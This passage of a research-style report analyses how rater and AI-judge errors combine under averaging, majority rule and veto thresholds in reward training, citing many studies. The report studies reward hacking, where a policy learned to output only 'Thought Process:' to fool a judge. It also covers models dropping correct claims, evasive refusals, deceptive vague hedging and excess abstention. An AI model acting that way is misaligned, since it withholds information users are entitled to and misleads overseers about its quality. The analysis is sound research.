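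This doesn't contradict Afrin and Shihab's proof, because CARE adds assumptions about how quality and other features produce the scores. If those assumptions are wrong, CARE can treat part of the quality as bias. In Afrin and Shihab's test, CARE did not pick more correct answers than plain averaging.

Changing the number of approvals required can matter more than accounting for correlations between judges. Li and Hai chose this number using the judges' measured error rates and the relative harm of accepting bad proposals and rejecting good ones. On new items, this reduced their measure of loss from 60.3 under majority rule to 52.5, even though they treated the judges as independent. Accounting for correlations reduced it further to 50.8.

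### Mistakes that cancel across prompts

Training combines verdicts on many prompts, so mistakes can also cancel or accumulate across prompts. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied this in mathematics. In the method they examined, a model answers each problem 16 times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. The model's own answers take the place of raters' verdicts. The most common answer is often wrong, yet such training can recover much of the improvement that comes from rewarding correct answers.

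Each training step changes the model's parameters along the sum of the gradients from a batch of prompts. A prompt's gradient is the direction of change that would most increase its reward. Because all prompts share the same parameters, each gradient also affects the model's output on other prompts. A prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that prompt. A wrong reward on one prompt therefore matters little unless wrong rewards on other prompts push the parameters in the same direction.

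The arithmetic is the same as for a panel of raters. If B vectors have typical length s and average alignment ρ, the squared length of their sum is

B s² (1 + (B − 1)ρ).

Correct rewards have some alignment, so their sum grows in proportion to the batch size B. The sum of unaligned errors grows only in proportion to √B, so it becomes negligible by comparison in a large batch. But if the errors are aligned, their sum also grows in proportion to B, so a larger batch doesn't remove them.

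Random flips are the clearest example of errors that cancel. If each reward flips with probability ε, Youden's J, the earlier measure of signal strength, is 1 − 2ε, and the expected update is multiplied by that factor. With 30 per cent of rewards flipped, the expected update is 40 per cent of its original size but points in the same direction.

Wilson and colleagues checked this by flipping correct rewards at random or by a shared rule, which marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right. They then estimated the cosine between the expected update and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle:

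| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 are due to sampling error, and the estimate for 30 per cent random flips is the least certain. The random flips and the length rule produced nearly the same number of wrong rewards, but the random flips left the update's direction intact, while the length rule eventually turned it slightly away from the correct direction.

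The model's own majority vote gave the wrong reward to 7.5 per cent of answers in this test, but the cosine was still 0.997. Its errors were specific to each problem, so they had almost no common direction.

These cosines describe single updates, and small differences can add up. After the model trained for 20 steps on its own majority vote, its most common answer was right on 77.2 per cent of a set of test problems, up from 74.7. Training on the correct answers raised this to 84.5 per cent.

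### A persuasive style as a shared error

Wilson and colleagues didn't test raters' verdicts, so applying their result to raters is an inference, though it seems reasonable for isolated mistakes. If one rater misreads a table in a drug report and another misses a date in a history question, the two mistakes have little in common for training to reinforce. But a confident tone, as noted earlier, carries over between prompts, so the errors it causes would push the shared parameters in a similar direction.

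Combining both dimensions gives four cases:

| | On one prompt | On many prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **One rater errs** | A rater misreads a table. The panel and the batch both dilute the error. | A rater always prefers long answers. The panel dilutes the error, but training may still follow it. |
| **Most raters err** | One report has a misleading table. The panel can't correct the error, but the batch dilutes it. | Most raters trust a confident tone. Neither the panel nor the batch removes the error. |

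With shared parameters and a limited number of training steps, a policy may never learn an answer that raters wrongly approved only once. The earlier formula for the ideal policy doesn't account for this. It treats each prompt separately, and so predicts that training will favour any wrongly approved answer, even if the mistake occurs only once. Wilson and colleagues warn that this protection could weaken if training returns to the same prompts until the errors on them accumulate.

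One small piece of direct evidence comes from a learned reward model that Wilson and colleagues used to score the mathematics answers. Its preferences were strongly aligned across prompts, but the resulting update still had a cosine of 0.982 with the correct update. A shared preference that mostly coincides with correctness does little harm to an update, but the same preference could do more damage on prompts where confident answers are often wrong.

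Gupta and Joshi describe more extreme cases. In one, an AI judge approved responses just because they began like a chain of reasoning, and after a policy was trained against it, 94 per cent of the policy's outputs were only the words "Thought Process:". In the study with the "python" keyword, the policy did not learn to regularly use a feature that fooled the checker only half the time. A persuasive style may likewise have to win raters over fairly reliably before a policy learns it.

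Random errors can also do harm. In one of the reviewed studies, flipping the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions lowered one model's final score by less than four percentage points, but another model collapsed when 30 per cent were flipped.

If developers know the average error rates, they can correct for random noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested a verifier made to approve 10 per cent of wrong answers and reject 20 per cent of correct ones. One of its corrections subtracts 0.1 from each reward and divides the result by 0.7, which gives correct answers an average reward of 1 and wrong answers an average of 0. Accuracy came close to the level reached with clean rewards. But the correction rescales every reward in the same way, so if raters approve a subtle error more often than a correct answer, the error still earns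 a higher average reward.

### When random label errors become a preference for length

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how wrong verdicts affect a reward model by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the training pairs. A small reward model's average margin between better and worse answers halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were wrong, and a larger model's halved at about 33 per cent.

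The usual accuracy test barely registered the damage. With 10 per cent of the labels swapped, accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points. At 50 per cent, when the labels contained no information, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers was no better than choosing at random, but the reward model's own scores kept rising as the number of answers grew. (Wu measured quality with a reward model trained on the original labels, which may contain mistakes too.)

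The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest difference in reward nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those on the 30 per cent with the largest difference left it mostly intact. A correct summary and one with a subtle error may well differ little in reward, so mislabelling such pairs could be unusually harmful.

Even random, independent mistakes by raters can create a systematic preference. As Wu increased the share of swapped labels from zero to half, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Training can reinforce this preference for longer answers because it applies to every prompt.

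### Wrong rewards that do little harm

The damage from a wrong reward also depends on the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. In their simplest case, training changes the logit of an answer, the number that determines its probability, at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄),

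where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) its reward and r̄ the policy's average reward.

An undeserved reward usually does no harm if it is below the average reward. In the drug-trial example under majority rule, the average starts at 0.79. The obvious error receives 0.32 when it should receive nothing, but it still loses probability. A mistaken reward also has little effect if the policy almost never gives the answer. The subtle error is more dangerous because it makes up 20 per cent of the answers at the start and receives 0.99.

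Some rater mistakes even help training. If the policy gives a mediocre answer more often than the best one, training can stall on the mediocre answer for a long time. For example, the policy might usually say that "some patients" had side effects and rarely give the figure of 14 per cent. Raters who wrongly reject the vague answer could then help the policy learn the precise one sooner.

Shang and colleagues prove these results for a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, so real training may behave differently. If the results carry over, developers with identical raters and the same aggregation rule could still see different damage from the same mistakes, because their starting models differ.

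## What a veto catches and what it wrongly rejects

A veto catches errors that a majority would let through, but it gives mistaken flags the same power as correct ones. Researchers can measure both effects on a fixed set of outputs, before any policy trains against the rule. (Taking the lowest score from several reward models applies the same idea to numerical rewards.)

### How many flags to require

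Suppose 10 out of 100 outputs are wrong. Five independent raters judge each one, with a catch rate of 30 per cent, about the rate in Biro's simulation with physicians, and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If k flags are enough to reject an output, the expected results are:

| Flags needed (k) | Wrong outputs rejected, of 10 | Correct outputs rejected, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 20.4 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
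| 3 (majority) | 1.6 | 0.1 |

The single-flag veto catches about five times as many errors as majority rule, but 71 per cent of the outputs it rejects are correct.

Lowering k from 2 to 1 changes the verdict only on outputs with exactly one flag. On average, 3.6 of these are wrong and 18.3 are correct, so the change is worthwhile only if missing an error does at least five times as much harm as rejecting a correct output. Of the outputs with exactly two flags, 3.1 are wrong and 1.9 are correct, so a two-flag veto is better than majority rule unless rejecting a correct output does over 1.6 times as much harm as missing an error.

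The best threshold also depends on how common errors are. If half of the outputs were wrong, the outputs with exactly one flag would include 18 wrong ones and 10 correct ones. The single-flag veto would then be the best choice even if both kinds of mistake did equal harm.

### Organisations where all or any must approve

Economists have studied the same choice in organisations. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, ask how an organisation's structure combines the errors of people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. A project needs approval at every level in a hierarchy, while any one of several units can approve it in a polyarchy.

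If two people each approve a project independently with probability a, a hierarchy accepts it with probability a² and a polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − a)². The difference, 2a(1 − a), is the probability that they disagree. So the choice of structure affects only disputed projects. A hierarchy is better if the harm from the bad projects among them would exceed the benefit from the good ones.

In the working paper that preceded the article, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) thought the conditions that favour polyarchies were more plausible than those that favour hierarchies. A single-flag veto is a hierarchy, so their view counts against it, but they were writing about economic projects. With model outputs, an accepted false statement may mislead many users, while a wrongly rejected answer may only require another attempt.

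Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend the analysis to committees and work out the best level of consensus to require, which is the same problem as choosing k. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, concludes that a hierarchy or a polyarchy is usually somewhat inefficient. The example above fits that conclusion because, with equal harms, k = 2 produces fewer total mistakes than any other threshold.

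### Fourteen AI judges and 366 student programs

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested vetoes on a task where AI judges rarely notice errors. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5 per cent of it invalid, mostly because it suggested something incorrect.

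Most judges approved over 96 per cent of the valid feedback but flagged less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged the most invalid feedback, 53.5 per cent, but approved only 83.8 per cent of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge.

Majority rule rejected 19.2 per cent of the invalid feedback. A four-flag veto rejected 30.9 per cent and still approved 95.5 per cent of the valid feedback, but it let through more than two thirds of the invalid feedback. Most of what the veto rejected was valid, because valid feedback was much more common. At these rates, in a set of 1,000 items of which 75 were invalid, the veto would reject about 23 invalid items and 42 valid ones.

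A single-flag veto would have caught more errors at a much higher cost. None of the 14 judges flagged 26 per cent of the invalid items, so even this rule would have caught at most 74 per cent. All 14 approved only 58 per cent of the valid items, so it could have rejected up to 42 per cent of them. (Some of those items lacked a usable verdict from one or more judges, so the actual figure would be lower.)

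The outcome can also depend on how a rule treats missing verdicts. At first, 9.7 per cent of the verdicts were missing, often because a judge's answer didn't match the feedback it was supposed to assess. When all 14 judges answer, rejecting an item at four flags is the same as requiring 11 approvals. But if four judges fail to answer, a rule that requires 11 approvals rejects the item, while a rule that counts flags can still approve it.

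### What the 2.8 per cent error measures

Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, so that developers could decide whether to switch models. Their maximum error is the largest gap between the estimated and true shares for any labelled model. This error was 17.6 percentage points for the worst single judge and 14.8 for majority rule, or 4.8 after they recovered many of the missing verdicts. The four-flag veto reduced it to 2.8 points.

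The share of items a veto approves can be close to the true share of valid items even when many individual verdicts are wrong, because false rejections and missed errors offset each other. If 7.5 per cent of items are invalid, the veto wrongly rejects 4.2 per cent of all items and wrongly approves 5.2 per cent. It misjudges 9.4 per cent of items in total, yet it approves 93.5 per cent, only one point above the 92.5 per cent that are valid.

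Jain and colleagues also used a regression that corrects for the judges' leniency. If a share g of a model's feedback is valid, and a judge approves valid items at rate v and flags invalid ones at rate c, the judge should approve a share

g·v + (1 − g)(1 − c)

of all the feedback. For example, if v is 0.96, c is 0.25 and the judge approves 94 per cent of the items, then g is about 0.90. The regression fits this equation to every pair of model and judge at once, with human labels fixing some of the values.

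The regression's maximum error was 15.8 points without any labels and 1.2 with labels for five of the six models. The 1.2 is an average over the six ways of choosing the one model left for testing, whereas the veto's 2.8 is its worst result on any of the six. The comparison is therefore biased towards the regression, although Jain and colleagues report that with four or more labelled models, even the least favourable choice of labels gave a lower error than the best veto.

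The regression can't replace a veto as a source of rewards because it estimates how much of a model's feedback is valid, not which items are valid.

### Rejecting a proof on one reported error

A veto seems well suited to mathematical proofs, since one serious error can invalidate an entire proof. Pessimistic verification applies a single-flag veto to several checks of a proof by the same language model. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, compared three versions:

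- **Simple:** the model checks the whole proof several times.
- **Vertical:** the model checks the proof in short chunks, with the full text available for context.
- **Progressive:** the model checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops as soon as it reports an error. Obvious errors therefore take little computation to find.

On 300 solutions to olympiad-level problems, a single ordinary check by GPT-5-mini approved 92 per cent of the correct proofs and, judging by the reported scores, caught about 68 per cent of the wrong ones. Progressive verification with up to seven checks caught 84 per cent of the wrong proofs and approved 86 per cent of the correct ones. It therefore missed about half as many wrong proofs but rejected nearly twice as many correct ones, 14 per cent instead of 8.

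Twelve checks of the whole proof scored slightly better on a combined measure of the two rates, 0.87 compared with 0.85, but used five times as many tokens. Majority voting over repeated checks made almost no difference.

Some of the rejections counted as false were correct. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5-mini had rejected a proof that the benchmark labelled correct. In ten, it had found a critical error that the benchmark's graders had missed. Six objections concerned minor flaws, which the model had been prompted to overlook, and only four were nonsense. But the same rule can do harm with a weaker judge, since 18 of 20 objections from Qwen3-30B-A3B were nonsense.

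Huang and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro Preview revise its own solutions in response to reported errors. With progressive verification, its score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad rose from 13 to 22 points out of 42. On another set of competition problems, the revisions sometimes made a correct solution wrong.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* reports less encouraging results for the simple veto, which rejects a solution if any one of 16 judgments flags it. On two of the three problem sets, the veto rejected more than 10 per cent of the valid solutions, whether the judge was GPT-5-mini or gpt-oss-120b. On the third set, GPT-5-mini rejected no valid solutions and caught 83 per cent of the invalid ones. A developer who tested the veto only on that set would have badly underestimated its false rejections on the other two.

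### Setting the threshold from labelled outputs

If developers have labels for both correct and wrong outputs, they can try each value of k and choose the one that does the least total harm. Alternatively, they can set a limit on false rejections and catch as many errors as that limit allows, which requires labels only for correct outputs.

*One-Sided Verification* demonstrates it with 100 valid solutions and 16 judgments of each. The researchers ranked the solutions from fewest flags to most and used the flag count of the m-th solution as a cutoff. They then rejected a new solution only if it received more flags than that. If τ is the highest acceptable rate of false rejections, m is the smallest number that satisfies

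Σ C(100, j) (1 − τ)ʲ τ¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ ≤ 0.1, summed from j = m to 100.

This leaves at most a 10 per cent risk that the true rate of false rejections exceeds τ. For τ = 10 per cent, m is 95, so at most five of the 100 valid solutions can lie above the cutoff. For τ = 5 per cent, m is 99, so at most one can. These limits are lower than τ because a sample of 100 might happen to contain few of the valid solutions that the judge tends to flag.

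With the 10 per cent target and gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the rule rejected a solution only if it got at least 15 flags out of 16. On new problems, it rejected one of 50 valid solutions and 17 of 58 invalid ones (29 per cent). A threshold chosen using the test labels caught about 45 per cent of the invalid solutions under the same target. With the 5 per cent target, the cutoff was 16 flags, so the rule couldn't reject anything. Jain and colleagues chose their four-flag threshold using the same labels they used to measure its error, so the figure of 2.8 may be somewhat optimistic.

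The formula also gives the number of labels developers need. Even with the highest cutoff, they need 45 correct outputs for a limit of 5 per cent and 230 for a limit of 1 per cent.

Small panels offer only a few thresholds. In the example with five raters, a single-flag veto rejects 23 per cent of correct outputs and a two-flag veto rejects 2 per cent. To reject 5 per cent of correct outputs, a developer could use the two-flag veto and also reject, at random, about 13 per cent of the outputs with exactly one flag.

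A threshold that works for one model's answers may not work for another's. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), 19 reward models scored the answers, and wrong answers from stronger models passed a fixed threshold more often than those from weaker models. The difference disappeared when each model had its own threshold, set so that 90 per cent of its correct answers passed.

Ullah and Serwadda found a similar dependence when they tested their unanimous committees on 492 database queries. Some pairs of judges separated right from wrong queries almost perfectly for one model's output but much less well for another's. Overall, committees of two or three judges did slightly better than single judges. Committees of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also accepted fewer correct ones.

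Labelled outputs can also show which kind of veto to use. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, which voting method works better depends on whether most judges share the same errors or a few judges make most of them. The paper recommends using a small trusted set of examples to find out which pattern is present.

### Why raters might hold back a flag

The calculations so far assume that raters flag whatever looks wrong to them. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), a study of juries, showed that people who care about the group's decision may have reason to vote against their own evidence. If a jury convicts only when all its members vote guilty, one juror's vote changes the outcome only when all the others have voted guilty. Their votes would be strong evidence of guilt, so a juror with private doubts may vote guilty too.

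With a single-flag veto, approval requires unanimity, so approving an output is like voting to convict on a jury that must be unanimous. Suppose half of the outputs are wrong, both kinds of mistake do equal harm, and each of five raters has an 80 per cent chance of forming the right impression. If an output looks wrong to one rater, the odds are 4 to 1 that it is. But that rater's flag changes the outcome only if the other four approve the output. If those four voted according to their own impressions, their approvals favour the output being correct by 4⁴, or 256, to 1. Combining their approvals with the rater's own impression gives odds of 64 to 1 that the output is correct, so the rater should approve it.

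If every rater reasoned this way, nobody would flag anything. Approvals would then carry no information, and it would make sense to flag again. In equilibrium, a rater with a bad impression approves anyway with probability s, at which flagging and approving are equally good:

((0.8 + 0.2s) / (0.2 + 0.8s))⁴ = 4.

This gives s ≈ 0.56, with the following results:

| Rule and behaviour | Correct outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved |
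|---|---|---|
| Veto, honest flags | 33% | 0.03% |
| Veto, strategic flags | 63% | 11% |
| Majority, honest flags | 94% | 6% |

In this example, holding back flags reduces the share of outputs that the panel misjudges from 34 to 24 per cent. But the veto then loses its main advantage, which is that it catches nearly every error. Adding raters makes this worse, as the share of wrong outputs approved rises to 14 per cent with fifteen raters and approaches 16 per cent in very large panels.

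### Whether this applies to raters of model outputs

The argument applies only to raters who know the rule, have some idea how reliable the others are, and care more about the panel's verdict than about their own. Many raters don't meet these conditions. Wen and colleagues' evaluators earned more when their own verdicts were correct, so they had nothing to gain from guessing how others would vote. Ullah and Serwadda gave each AI judge only the request, the structure of the database and the query, so the judges had no information about the committee.

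Even raters who meet the conditions have less reason to withhold a flag when errors are subtle. In the drug-trial example, with a catch rate of 10 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a flag doubles the odds that the summary is wrong. Approvals from four other raters reduce those odds by a factor of only (0.95/0.90)⁴, or 1.24, because most raters would approve the summary whether or not it is wrong. It takes 13 approvals to outweigh one flag. A rater who has compared the figure with the table has much stronger evidence, and shouldn't be swayed by any number of approvals from raters who haven't checked.

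Strategic restraint is therefore most likely when raters have only a vague doubt and think highly of their colleagues, as may have been true of OpenAI's expert testers when GPT-4o seemed slightly off. Simpler reactions might matter more in practice. Raters who know that one flag is decisive may want more evidence before flagging, or may flag more readily if they fear blame for a missed error. These experiments with AI judges didn't vary what the judges knew about the rule, so they can't show how large either effect is.

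### Careless and malicious vetoes

A single-flag veto is also vulnerable to raters who flag outputs without good reason. If 2 per cent of raters flag everything, a panel of five has a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a panel of fifteen has a 26 per cent chance. Any panel that includes one rejects every output.

Software faults can have the same effect. An AI judge's malformed answers can produce zeros. If a developer counted these zeros as flags, the smallest judge in Acharya and colleagues' tests would by itself have vetoed a third of the outputs in one dataset.

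Requiring more flags to reject an output protects against unjustified rejections but makes it easier to get a bad output approved. If k of n raters must flag an output to reject it, any k raters who collude can block one. To force through an output that every honest rater flags, colluders must leave fewer than k honest raters on the panel, which takes n − k + 1 colluders. The two numbers add up to n + 1. On a panel of five, a single-flag veto lets one rater block an output, but all five must collude to force one through. Under majority rule, three raters can do either.

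In practice, honest raters miss many errors, so a bad output often needs fewer colluding raters than this to pass, and one with a subtle error may need none.

Developers can find careless raters by mixing in outputs they know to be correct. A rater who flags everything will stand out quickly, but one with an agenda may judge most outputs fairly and veto only those on a particular subject. Under NVIDIA's procedure, for example, a biased rater could remove items to keep certain views out of the training data.

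Comparing flag rates by subject could expose such a rater, but it could also cast suspicion on experts. A statistician who notices errors that others miss will also flag an unusual number of outputs about clinical trials. Someone has to read and check the objections to tell the two apart.

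## Why vetoes push models towards vague answers

A policy can lower its risk of a veto by making fewer mistakes, but also by making fewer specific claims. Each specific claim gives some rater a chance to object, rightly or wrongly. Dropping a figure removes that chance, and replacing it with "some patients" reduces it. Neither change lowers the reward if raters judge only whether the answer contains an error.

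### The arithmetic of saying less

Suppose an answer makes m claims, and each of n raters flags each claim with probability q, independently of the other raters and claims. The answer passes a single-flag veto only if none of the mn possible flags occurs, so

R = (1 − q)ᵐⁿ.

For small q this is close to e^(−mnq), so doubling the number of claims does the same damage as doubling the number of raters.

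Take a summary of the drug report with 20 claims, all correct. Each of five raters has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging any given claim, so the summary survives with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. The policy could keep only five of the claims. It could also keep all 20 but blur them, so that each claim draws a flag from a rater only 0.2 per cent of the time. The expected rewards are:

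| Rule | 20 precise claims | 5 precise claims | 20 blurred claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-flag veto | 0.366 | 0.778 | 0.819 |
| Two-flag veto | 0.773 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Averaging | 0.818 | 0.951 | 0.961 |
| Majority | 0.955 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

With β = 0.1, the single-flag veto multiplies the odds of the five-claim summary over the full one by about 61. The factor is about 8 for the two-flag veto, 4 for averaging and 1.6 for majority rule. All four rules favour the five-claim summary because a correct claim can lose reward but never earn any.

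When claims differ in q, the policy gains most by dropping the one raters flag most often. A developer wants this if raters mostly doubt false claims. But raters may also doubt a figure because it is surprising or technical, and they can check "14 per cent" against a table far more easily than they can fault "some".

### Four cautious answers about strokes

Not every cautious answer is vague. Suppose someone asks whether the drug raises the risk of stroke. In the trial, three of 200 patients on the drug had a stroke, compared with one of 200 on a placebo. A model could respond in four ways:

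- Calibrated uncertainty: "Three of 200 patients on the drug had a stroke and one of 200 on the placebo, which is too few to tell."
- Abstention: "I don't know."
- Vague hedging: "As with many medicines, some patients may have cardiovascular problems."
- A claim nothing could refute: "The drug may affect stroke risk in patients who are susceptible to it."

The calibrated answer doesn't mislead, because it expresses as much doubt as the evidence warrants. It also gives raters the most to object to, because it contains two figures and a statistical judgement. Abstaining is honest if the model has no access to the trial, but if the model has read the trial report, answering "I don't know" hides the figures and suggests there is nothing to report.

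The hedged answer is true, but a reader may conclude that the trial found nothing unusual or that nobody counted the strokes. The last answer sounds like a finding, although no trial result could contradict it. Readers may take it as a warning or as reassurance, depending on whether they are anxious or hopeful. Both answers can deceive, in the sense used here, without containing a false sentence, so a veto on errors alone would usually not block them.

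Raters can't always tell calibration from hedging by an answer's wording. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. The second answer is calibrated if the model can reliably give only the season, but it is hedging if the model can reliably give the day.

### Evasion in early harmlessness training

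The best-known case of evasive answers involved no veto. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that an earlier Anthropic assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that it could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. The paper attributes this to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. The goal was to train an assistant that would still decline unethical requests but explain why.

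Later work from the company suggests that evasiveness depends on what raters are judging. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), a model became somewhat evasive after about 250 training steps when the preference data covered only harmlessness, while a version whose data also covered helpfulness did not. The researchers hypothesize that the missing helpfulness data caused the evasiveness. This fits the claim-count model, in which silence is safe as long as nobody rewards information.

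By 2025, some researchers were worried about the opposite pressure, towards confident answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better on them by guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), citing earlier work, adds that human annotators often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

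Training on approval can make models vaguer even without a veto. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the frequency of weasel words by 26.8 per cent and of empty rhetoric by 39.8 per cent on the Marketplace benchmark. Vague wording in a trained model is therefore not a sign that its developers used a veto.

### When one unsupported claim costs the whole reward

More direct evidence comes from experiments in which an AI judge rejects a whole answer for one bad claim. This is a veto with many claims but only one rater. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a judge split each long answer into claims and check them against reference documents. An answer received a reward of 1 if the documents supported every claim and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for formatting errors and up to 0.2 for thin content.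 The training had no penalty for drifting from the original model.

The answers became more accurate and much shorter. Multiplying the reported number of claims per answer by the share that were correct separates the errors that disappeared from the information that went with them. For Qwen3-4B, when the judge assessed only its final answers, the results on three benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Answers with no wrong claim (%) | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
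|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | 5 → 44 | 4.8 → 2.7 | 11.8 → 2.5 |
| Facts Grounding | 47 → 82 | 7.1 → 4.2 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| LongFact | 38 → 75 | 20.3 → 10.8 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

On FactScore, where most claims had been wrong, the model gave up about two correct claims per answer and got rid of nine wrong ones. On LongFact it was already right about 90 per cent of the time, and it gave up more than nine correct claims to get rid of two wrong ones. Thinning therefore cost the most where the model knew the most. (On FactScore, trained Qwen models also refused about 30 per cent of the questions, and a refusal counts as an answer with no wrong claim.)

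The other model tested, MiMo-7B, also made fewer correct claims on all three benchmarks. In the one exception, correct claims on FactScore rose from 4.8 to 6.1 when the judge also assessed a summary of Qwen's reasoning.

The formula assumes that claims fail independently. If they did, with 22.6 claims per answer and 89.9 per cent of them correct, about 9 per cent of Qwen's original LongFact answers would have been free of errors, but the actual share was 38 per cent. Errors evidently cluster in some answers, and answers differ in length, so the formula exaggerates how quickly extra claims reduce the chance of an error-free answer.

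A similar reward had a milder effect in another experiment. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer a reward of 0 if a verifier found any contradiction with retrieved web pages, and 1 otherwise. In long answers, the trained Qwen3 models made substantially fewer false claims and about as many correct ones as before. On short questions, they said "I don't know" more often, but stayed about as accurate when asked for a best guess.

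Three differences could explain the contrast, and neither experiment separates them. Chen, Asai and colleagues penalized drift from the original model. They also stopped training if any benchmark of general ability fell by more than 10 per cent, which ruled out the worst outcomes by design. Their verifier rejected only contradicted claims, whereas Wang and colleagues' judge also rejected claims that the documents didn't mention. Rejecting only contradictions lowers q for true but obscure details, so the policy gains less reward by dropping them, but it also lets through invented details that no retrieved page addresses.

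### Captions that leave things out

Even without a veto, a reward can make answers less detailed if it penalizes false details more than missing ones. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), an AI judge gave image captions a single score from 0 to 10. The judge was told to penalize invented details more than omissions, and to penalize hedging where the image was clear. During training, the captions quickly became shorter, with fewer inventions but more omissions. In the version where the judge saw only the image and the caption, the model's score for reporting numbers of objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1.

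The researchers then had the judge list separate errors, including omissions, and weighted each by severity. Increasing the weights on more severe errors reduced invented details from 2.18 to 1.32 per caption and increased missing facts from 0.49 to 0.92. A veto on errors other than omissions is the extreme case of this weighting, because a single such error removes the entire reward and omissions don't reduce it.

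### Statements for the least satisfied member

Some systems write a statement for a group by choosing the wording that gets the highest rating from whoever likes it least. This resembles a veto, because one person's strong objection outweighs everyone else's enthusiasm. Suppose three people give scores out of ten to two statements about the minimum wage. "Raise it to $15" gets 9, 8 and 2, while "The wage should be fair" gets three sixes. The first has the higher average, 6.3 against 6, but the system would choose the second because its lowest score is higher.

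*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a family of rules for combining group members' predicted agreement with a statement. A reward model predicts how much each member would agree, and a parameter α sets how much extra weight the least satisfied members get. With no extra weight, the rule maximizes total agreement, and as α grows without limit, only the lowest prediction matters. The paper's main results use the total, and the lowest-prediction rule appears in an appendix.

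These systems offer little evidence about blandness. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) scores a statement by its perplexity, which is how surprising the text is to a language model. The researchers prompt the model with each person's opinion in turn and keep the worst score. This measures how well the statement fits the least satisfied person's opinion, rather than how specific the statement is. Generic wording may be fairly predictable from any opinion, so the measure could even favour it.

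The designers of related systems anticipated vague answers. The scoring guide in *Agora* (2026) warns that ambiguous statements, such as one calling for a fair wage, may win high support but deserve low marks for quality. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) describes a system that asks the model for a single clear stance in great detail and sets a minimum length for most statements. These precautions don't show how much vagueness a least-satisfied rule would cause.

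### Putting a price on "I don't know"

Under a veto on errors, raters approve "I don't know" at least as readily as a correct answer, so a policy gains by abstaining whenever it has any doubt. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks set an explicit price instead. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. If a model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

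p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p exceeds t. A threshold of 0.5 makes a mistake cost 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it cost 9.

Several training methods already give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a mistake. *TIAR* (2026) points out that these rewards fix the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5, however hard the questions are.

In practice, models trained this way can abstain more than the reward justifies. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions with three rewards. One paid only for correct answers, one used the 1/0/−1 scheme, and the third was their own:

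| Reward | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| 1/0/−1 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

Under the 1/0/−1 scheme, the model that always guessed averages 0.13 points per question, the model trained on that scheme averages 0.23, and KARL's model averages 0.26. Since KARL's model scores slightly higher than the one trained on the scheme, the scheme's scoring alone doesn't explain all of the abstention.

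Gao and colleagues attribute abstention to the early stages of training. The algorithm compares several answers to the same question, and at first many groups contain only mistakes and abstentions. Abstentions score highest in these groups, so the model learns to abstain before it learns to answer. Their own reward penalizes abstention as heavily as a mistake if any answer in the group is correct, and rewards it only if none is. They also start training with most of the pressure to abstain removed.

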